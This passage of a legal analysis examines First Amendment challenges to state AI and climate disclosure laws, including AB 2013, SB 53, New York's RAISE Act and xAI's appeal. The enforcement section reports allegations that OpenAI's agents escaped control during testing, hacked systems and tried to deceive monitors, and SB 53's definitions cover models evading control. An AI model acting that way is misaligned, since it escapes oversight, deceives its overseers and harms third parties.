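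The Scope 3 requirement failed for different reasons. Many other businesses and people produce these emissions, so Nguyen held that reports on them are too loosely connected to the company's own operations to be commercial speech. Under strict scrutiny, the state had to show that it needed the reports, and it failed to do so. A company would have to collect the figures from its suppliers or estimate them from industry averages, and neither method was accurate enough to justify the burden. The state could instead encourage voluntary reports or make its own estimates. It had also produced no evidence that Scope 3 reports reduce emissions.

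SB 261 failed completely. To describe its climate risks, a company must predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and then assess how climate change should affect its strategy. Nguyen called these "subjective ideological assessments". She added that the state could regulate emissions if it wanted to lower them.

That phrase seems too strong for some of what SB 261 covers. A company that expects floods to close its warehouse in Sacramento is making a prediction, and it may make the same one whatever its directors think of climate policy. Accountants make similar estimates when they value a bad debt. The phrase fits much better when the law requires a company to say how it should change its business because of climate change.

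Like Bernal's order, the ruling decides only whether to block the laws for now. The first reports on Scopes 1 and 2 were still due the day after the ruling. Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, calls the result a partial victory for the business groups. The trial court must decide whether SB 253 can operate without its Scope 3 rule, and if it can't, the whole law could be struck down. Either side could also ask for a rehearing before more judges.

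### Facts, judgements and opinions

These cases suggest that required statements can be roughly sorted into facts, judgements and opinions. A fact is something an outsider could check from the company's records without knowing what anyone at the company believes. A judgement is an assessment on which competent people with the same records might differ, such as how likely a factory is to flood. An opinion is a view about what is good, bad or ought to happen. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of a disputed issue. The three categories explain most of the results, although courts do not use them as a formal test.

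Emissions from a company's own furnaces are a fact, even though someone has to calculate them from fuel bills by an agreed method. SB 261 required companies to give both judgements and opinions. The children's law did too, because a company had to form an opinion about which content was harmful before it could judge how often children would come across it.

AB 587 shows that a statistic can contain an opinion. If a company reports that it "flagged 40,000 posts as hate speech", an outsider could count the posts, but the figure depends on what the company means by hate speech, and California chose that category. A total of all removed posts would have been much closer to a plain fact.

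The Scope 3 requirement does not fit this scheme. A supplier's carbon dioxide emissions are as factual as the company's own, yet the Ninth Circuit blocked the requirement to report them. Courts evidently also consider whose conduct or product a statement describes. *NIFLA* supports this, since the clinics had to post a true notice about someone else's services.

xAI could try to use Scope 3 against AB 2013. Other people wrote most of the text that Grok learned from, and xAI may not know who owns every page. But Scope 2 gives California a good answer. Those emissions come out of power stations that belong to somebody else, and the Ninth Circuit still treated them as part of the reporting company's operations, because the company buys and uses the power. A developer likewise chooses training data and uses it to make its product. The copyright question is also less demanding than it looks, because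 the developer only has to say whether its datasets include any protected material. For a model trained on a large part of the internet, the answer is almost certainly yes.

Most of AB 2013's topics are therefore facts about the developer's own product. The duty to explain the purpose of any data cleaning is harder to defend. If xAI deleted duplicate pages, its reason would be technical and uncontroversial. But if it deleted forum posts because its staff thought they were racist, or kept them because it thought other developers were too squeamish, its reason would closely resemble those the court protected in *X Corp.* A court could avoid the problem by accepting a general answer such as "to improve the quality of responses", or it could block that one clause and leave the rest in force.

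A company can give a reason, however, without offering an opinion on a public controversy. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies explain their prices to a state agency. The court treated the explanations as economic information about products on sale. An AI developer's reason for removing duplicates from a dataset seems closer to a drug company's reason for a price than to an opinion about what counts as racism.

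The same distinction applies when a state wants to inform the public about the politics of AI models. It could probably require developers to disclose which large news archives they used, and let readers draw their own conclusions, but it could not safely require developers to rate the bias of those archives. Even a purely factual requirement would be suspect if it applied only to developers that train on newspapers the state dislikes, because the law would single out particular speakers, as Vermont's did in *Sorrell*.

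The purpose of a disclosure law also matters. Nguyen accepted that California could use disclosure to push companies to cut their emissions, but burning fuel is not speech. A state that admitted using disclosure to push developers to change the opinions in their models would be pursuing an aim that *Moody* ruled out. Bernal's finding about the Labor Federation's phrase is therefore more important than it first appears.

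### xAI's appeal

xAI appealed against Bernal's refusal, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November 2026, nine days after the climate ruling. Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November, and none appears to have followed in the first days of December.

California told the Ninth Circuit that AB 2013 advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. A brief from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), joined by 28 scholars and civil-society groups, compares the summaries the law requires to ingredient lists on packaged food. It also responds to several of xAI's arguments.

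xAI argues that commercial speech means only speech that proposes a transaction, and that it has no economic motive to publish the summaries. The nonprofit replies that tobacco companies have no economic motive to print health warnings either. That is a strong practical point, since a state has little need to require statements that companies are eager to make. But *X Corp.* did count the lack of an economic motive against California, while *Stolfi* said that tests designed for advertisements do not work well for compelled reports. The Ninth Circuit's own cases therefore give some support to both sides.

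xAI also tries to distinguish *Stolfi* on the grounds that drug companies report to an agency, which then publishes the information unless it is a trade secret. AB 2013 makes developers publish it themselves. The nonprofit considers this irrelevant, but *Riley* suggests otherwise. The Supreme Court said there that North Carolina could publish the fundraisers' financial filings itself, which would inform donors without putting words in anyone's mouth. California could meet this objection quite cheaply by collecting the summaries and posting them on a state website.

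Within the Ninth Circuit, the nonprofit has the stronger argument about which test applies. The court expressly held in the Berkeley phone case that *Zauderer* is not limited to preventing deception, which makes Bernal's main reason for avoiding *Zauderer* look doubtful. The nonprofit adds that the justices in *Moody* cited *Zauderer* when they told the lower courts how to review Texas's and Florida's disclosure rules, which did not concern misleading advertisements. This is weaker evidence, because the justices were not deciding how far *Zauderer* extends.

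The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, also wrote a brief on California's side, which it summarises in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). It argues for a relaxed standard of review when a law helps accurate information about a product to circulate, and says that people need the information to make decisions "as both consumers and citizens". The appeal to citizens could weaken California's case, because describing the summaries as a contribution to democracy makes the speech seem less commercial.

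The climate ruling probably helps California, and the judges in xAI's case would normally have to follow it. A developer's training data is part of its own operations, most of the topics it must cover are factual, and AB 2013 does not require developers to admit bias or endorse a policy. The ruling may also let the judges avoid the argument about *Zauderer* by upholding Bernal's refusal to grant an injunction under intermediate scrutiny. xAI's best response is that California had studies to show what emissions reports achieve, but has no evidence as strong for summaries of training data. That is mainly an argument for the trial, though, because xAI is asking for an injunction and has to show that it is likely to win.

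### The Oregon petition

The Supreme Court could change the rules for all of these laws. The drug companies that lost in *Stolfi* have asked it to hear their case (No. 25-1018), and xAI's brief supports them.

xAI's lawyers make a more radical argument there than the one Bernal considered. They say that the lower standards for commercial speech apply only when a company has already chosen to speak, for example by advertising. If it is silent and the state makes it talk, the state is not regulating commercial speech at all, just compelling speech, and strict scrutiny should follow. They allow a possible exception for traditional health and safety warnings.

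They also complain that the Ninth Circuit's approach has no limit. Under *Stolfi*, they argue, a state could make Hermès explain who gets to buy a Birkin bag, or make Apple disclose whether its suppliers obey labour laws. The climate ruling, issued seven months after the brief, partly answers this complaint. Apple's suppliers are third parties, so a rule about their conduct would look much like Scope 3. A rule about Birkin bags is harder to exclude, because it concerns how a company sells its own product.

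By late June 2026 the justices had asked the federal government whether they should take the case (Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). They do not appear to have decided since. The government's answer is hard to guess because the Trump administration joined xAI's suit against Colorado, but federal agencies run many disclosure programmes, including rules for food labels and reports to investors.

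If the justices took the case and adopted xAI's view, a rule that required an otherwise silent developer to disclose when it collected its data would face strict scrutiny, like the rule that required X to define hate speech. California might still defend the date requirement more easily, because it imposes a small burden and involves no opinions. But the state would have to prove a compelling interest in the date and show that it had no less restrictive way to learn it.

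## SB 53 and its limit to catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 requires disclosures that are harder to prepare than AB 2013's, which cover facts a developer can look up, such as when it collected its training data. Under SB 53, the largest developers must explain how they would tell whether a model could help to kill dozens of people, and what they would do about it. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes California as the first state with a statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. SB 53's main duty resembles the plan clause of the imaginary AI Responsibility Act.

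### What counts as catastrophic

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, gives the definition on which most of the law depends. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model

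- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A risk must both meet the threshold and involve one of these incidents. If a chatbot gave thousands of people bad medical advice over several years, the law would not cover the harm, however large, because there would be no single incident of a listed kind. If a gang used a model to write ransomware that cost hospitals $2 billion, the law would probably not apply, because people would be directing the attack.

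The legislature also excluded three sources of risk: information the public can already get elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it. Because of the federal exclusion, if the Defense Department lawfully used Claude in autonomous weapons, which Anthropic refused to allow, the danger would not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The law also does not count a fall in a company's share price as damage to property.

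### Information that is already public

The exclusion for public information does the most to protect speech. It covers information in a model's output that people can find "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A chatbot that repeats an encyclopaedia's account of nerve agents therefore creates no catastrophic risk under the law. Without the exclusion, a developer that wanted to report a low risk might make its model avoid whole subjects, including chemistry and military history found in any library. The state would then be discouraging chatbots from providing information that the state could not ban in books.

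The wording also deals fairly well with the problem in the *Progressive* case, that scattered public facts can add up to something dangerous. If a model combines them into working instructions, the exclusion probably does not apply, because nobody has published the instructions in a similar form. The exclusion also does not apply just because another chatbot gives the same answer. If it did, one badly guarded model would let every other developer claim the exclusion. People will still argue over what "substantially similar" covers, for example when a model takes a beginner through a published paper and corrects the beginner's mistakes.

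The exclusion matters less in SB 53, which does not forbid any output, than it would in a law that made models refuse requests. But it should help California in court by limiting the law to dangers that AI adds. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the working group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 likewise advised legislators to focus on "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines.

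### Bias, misinformation and politics

SB 53 does not regulate bias, misinformation or political outlook. A chatbot that convinced a million people that an election had moved to Wednesday would do serious damage, but not in any of the three listed ways. The definition also doesn't cover a model that rejects qualified borrowers because of their race, or one that praises one party and mocks the other. SB 53 lacks SB 1047's catch-all for other grave harms, so an attorney general has less room to interpret the definition broadly.

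Legislators knew about these other problems. The committee's September 2025 analysis of the bill discusses deepfakes, propaganda and a secret experiment in which researchers' chatbots posed as people on Reddit to change users' minds. One chatbot claimed to be a Black man and criticised the Black Lives Matter movement. The analysis warns that much of the population could become susceptible to the preferred message of "a handful of powerful actors".

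That passage would give a company only weak support for arguing that California's real worry was the opinions people hear. In *Sorrell* the Supreme Court relied on the legislature's formal findings, whereas this passage comes from a staff paper, and nothing in the definition came from it. SB 53's formal findings give AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as their examples of catastrophic risk.

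### Who must do what

The law defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in any later retraining. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Every frontier developer must

- publish a short report with each new model, giving facts such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use;
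- report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk;
- let employees who work on safety incidents report serious dangers without retaliation.

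A large frontier developer must also

- write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risk;
- summarise its risk assessments and their results when it releases a model, and state how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

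Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause names only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that failed to publish its short report would apparently face no fine under the act.

### Testing the duties one by one

The duty to publish the short report is the easiest to defend. A release date is a fact about the developer's own product, and most companies publish it anyway. A court would probably uphold this duty under *Zauderer*, or under intermediate scrutiny if it thought *Zauderer* did not apply.

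The framework that SB 53 requires combines facts about the company with the company's judgements. It must cover ten subjects, including the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model gets around oversight inside the company. An outsider could check from the company's records whether it hires assessors. But the developer must also describe how it defines the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, which requires judgements such as how much help with a pathogen is too much. After the Ninth Circuit's climate ruling, intermediate scrutiny seems the most likely test because the framework describes the company's own operations. A court that focused on the thresholds could choose strict scrutiny instead.

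The duty to follow the framework governs conduct. A company that promises two weeks of outside testing and then skips it breaks the law regardless of what it tells the public. A court might ask only whether this duty is rational. *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) would help the state. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent a source from suing two newspapers that had promised him anonymity and then named him, partly because the newspapers had chosen their own obligation. A developer could object that California made it write its promises, while nobody had made the newspapers promise anything. But the developer still decides what to promise, and it can revise the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

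This duty may also make the frameworks less informative, because a company that can be fined for breaking a precise commitment has a reason to write a vague one.

The published risk summaries are the most exposed to a free-speech challenge. If a model answers 62 of 100 test questions about virology correctly, that result is a fact, but the conclusion that the model would therefore be of little use to a terrorist is a judgement that another expert might reject. SB 53 does not require developers to give their full argument for such a conclusion. A July 2025 version, described in an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have required them to explain why their evidence supported their results and why they decided to release the model. Those explanations would have been closer to the reasons that the Ninth Circuit protected in *X Corp. v. Bonta*.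 The enacted law still requires developers to give reasons when they change their frameworks or redact a document.

Incident reports are mostly factual. A developer gives the date, a short description and the reasons why the incident qualifies. The statute defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
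- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The last definition requires some judgement. The commercial-speech tests also don't fit well, because customers never see these reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. Still, states have long required companies to report accidents. The duty to report could well survive even strict scrutiny, because the reports are confidential, concern grave dangers and reveal no political opinion.

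The confidential summaries of internal risks are harder to defend because they contain the same judgements as the published ones. Filing them privately lightens the burden but does not exempt them from First Amendment review, as the Ninth Circuit's ruling on children's online safety showed.

SB 53's ban on false statements restricts speech instead of compelling it. If a developer tells customers that outside experts tested a model when none did, the First Amendment does not protect the claim. But the ban covers any statement about catastrophic risk, not just advertisements. For example, a chief executive arguing against regulation might write in a newspaper that fears about the company's models are absurd. *Alvarez* prevents the state from punishing a statement merely because it is false, and SB 53 does not require proof that anyone relied on the statement or suffered a loss.

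The legislature exempted statements from the ban if they are both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but unreasonable statement is still at risk. The ban treats both sides of the debate alike, since exaggerating a danger can be as misleading as hiding it. California could also cite *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), in which the California Supreme Court treated Nike's public defence of its labour practices as commercial speech. The US Supreme Court agreed to review that decision but then dismissed the case without settling the question. To limit the constitutional risk, a court could read SB 53 as covering only factual claims about a company's own models and safeguards.

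### An opinion or a description of a product

A developer challenging the framework and the risk summaries would begin with the laws that the Ninth Circuit has blocked. The children's safety law required businesses to decide what might harm children, and SB 261 required companies to predict how climate change would affect them. SB 53 requires developers to assess disasters that have not happened. Scientists disagree about how likely these disasters are, and the disagreement has become political. In the acrylamide case, scientific disagreement was enough to make a warning controversial. Under SB 53, a company run by people who think the danger is imaginary would have to publish a document organised around it.

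California could answer that a sceptical company may publish a framework explaining why it thinks its models are harmless and what evidence would change its mind. The Assembly committee wrote that the bill prescribes no particular standard and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage the risks. That is a generous reading, because the statute refers to thresholds and mitigations as though every large developer will have them, and the attorney general can seek a penalty for a document that does not comply. The Ninth Circuit also blocked AB 587 even though that law let platforms say they had no policy on hate speech.

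The subject of the judgement is a better way to distinguish the cases. A platform that defines hate speech takes a position in a public argument about race and religion. A developer assessing whether its model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen need not take a political position, since two engineers who vote differently could run the same test and agree on the answer. The developer also usually knows more about its model than anyone else does, whereas the Scope 3 climate reports failed partly because they depended on other companies' emissions.

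The ruling on SB 261 is still a difficult precedent for SB 53, because many of the climate-risk reports it blocked would have been ordinary business forecasts. Those reports also had to cover future laws and company strategy, whereas SB 53 mostly covers what a company's model can do and how the company controls it. The difference is real, but a judge who disliked compelled predictions of any kind might not think it enough to distinguish the two laws.

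Evidence could also be a problem, because California has nothing on AI safety frameworks as direct as its studies of emissions reports. The working group relied on analogies, such as tobacco companies' concealment of research linking smoking to lung cancer. The legislature found that voluntary reports from AI developers were inconsistent. In a letter supporting the bill, Anthropic told the committee that SB 53 would formalise what it and many of its rivals already did. That suggests the burden is light, but it also makes it less clear what the law adds. Anthropic argued that, without a legal duty, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

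If a court applied strict scrutiny, the developer would argue that the confidential summaries give the state a less restrictive way to learn about risks. California would reply that public reports let independent experts find mistakes that an emergency-services office might miss. Developers can also redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety.

Most of SB 53 would probably survive a challenge. The requirement to publish the results of risk assessments is the part most likely to be struck down. Because the act is severable, a court could remove that requirement and leave incident reporting and the duty to follow a framework in force.

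### How the bill became narrower

SB 53 began as a much smaller bill than SB 1047, and legislators narrowed it further in the summer of 2025. The July column below includes the changes the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, accepted at a committee hearing that month.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Reasonable care required before release | Developer describes its own | Developer describes its own and must follow them |
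| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | Developer discloses whether it can | No specific duty |
| Outside audits | Required | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Reasons for releasing a model | Not a separate duty | Published | Not required |
| Internal-use risks | Covered by the safety duties | Assessments published | Summaries sent confidentially to the state |
| Public information | Excluded | Not excluded | Excluded |
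| Company size | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties |

The biggest change, from requiring safeguards to requiring disclosure, follows the recommendations of the governor's working group. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group. Their June 2025 report focused on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. The committee presented SB 53 as an attempt to put these recommendations into law.

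The committee's September analysis lists the later cuts as changes made "to address opposition concerns". The list includes the removal of the audits, the narrower definition of incidents, the move to confidential summaries, the exclusion for public information, and a reduction in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The working group's advice does not explain the cuts. The group had praised independent evaluation and cautioned against thresholds based on company size, but the legislature removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold fivefold.

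In September, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still complained that the bill ignored small developers with dangerous models, put trade secrets at risk and punished paperwork errors. They asked that developers get at least 60 days to correct violations, which the final law does not provide.

There is little sign that free-speech concerns drove any of this. Neither the September analysis nor the passages it quotes from the trade groups' letter contain a First Amendment argument. The analysis attributes the exclusion for public information to opposition concerns in general and does not identify who asked for it or why. Legislators may still have considered the Constitution, since the Ninth Circuit had decided *X Corp.* only a year earlier and lawyers do not always write down such concerns. But the features that make SB 53 easier to defend as a speech regulation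 could just as well have come from companies that wanted less work and smaller fines.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while California was still debating SB 53. Like SB 53, it required developers to describe how they reduce severe risks and to report incidents. The main differences the committee noted were that the RAISE Act gave developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

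Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amendments lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million but kept the 72-hour reporting deadline. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the free-speech arguments about SB 53 also apply to it. The shorter deadline is more of a practical burden than a constitutional one, and may help the state defend the law, because a company that must report within three days can give little more than the bare facts.

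Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring outside audits, which California dropped. This requirement partly regulates conduct, since the company must open its records to the auditor. The conclusions are also the auditor's own, so the company does not have to endorse them. A free-speech problem would arise if a company had to publish an auditor's criticism under its own name, as in the billing-envelope case that the *Moody* majority relied on.

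California's abandoned audit clause shows how a state can limit that problem. Under the July 2025 version, the auditor would have checked whether a developer had followed its own protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge. Checking a company against its own promises is close to what a financial auditor does. The developer would have kept the report and sent the attorney general a summary. An audit of whether the safeguards were good enough would require a separate standard, which the state would have to defend.

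### Enforcement

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating the law by breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The attorney general does not appear to have brought a case over the release.

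California's November suit against OpenAI is about a different matter, the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The cover page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair-competition law lets the state rely on violations of other statutes, so SB 53 may still be relevant to the case.

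The older laws offer stronger remedies than SB 53, which provides only civil penalties for a breach of its safety duties. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

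The case also shows how much the definition of an incident matters. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta also accuses the company of withholding details about "the full universe of incidents". SB 53 did not necessarily require OpenAI to report those events, because a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The July 2025 version of the bill would also have counted a loss of control that damaged property, which might have covered some of the hacking.

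OpenAI could still have had a duty to report if its models deceived it in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The complaint alleges that the models tried to deceive monitors about their misbehaviour. The state and the company are likely to disagree about whether this increased the risk of a disaster on the scale SB 53 requires.

The public will learn little from the incident reports for some time. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of them that leaves out the companies' names. By the same date, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer".

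### Threats from the courts and Washington

Nobody appears to have challenged SB 53 in court by early December 2026. The nearest threat is an appeal by xAI, now called SpaceXAI, against AB 2013. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad ruling for the company could endanger SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports California in the case, told Transformer that the company's chance of winning was probably "pretty low" but that the consequences of a win could be severe.

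How much a ruling against AB 2013 would threaten SB 53 depends on the court's reasoning. If the Ninth Circuit held that compelled business disclosures always face strict scrutiny, SB 53's risk summaries would be at serious risk. A ruling that AB 2013 exposes trade secrets would matter much less, because SB 53 lets developers redact them. If California lost for lack of evidence that consumers use summaries of training data, it could still defend SB 53 by arguing that its interest in preventing mass deaths is far stronger.

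The federal government could override SB 53 without winning a free-speech case. President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws directed officials to look for disclosure rules that might violate the First Amendment, and to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. Congress does not appear to have passed the single national law that the White House wants, and SB 53 remains in force. The administration's complaint about ideological state laws fits SB 53 poorly, because a developer can comply with SB 53 without changing any of its model's answers about politics.

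SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and the Office of Emergency Services may let developers report incidents under an equivalent or stricter federal standard instead of the state's. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so an agency could free a developer from some of its duties by writing conflicting terms into a contract, without any new law from Congress.
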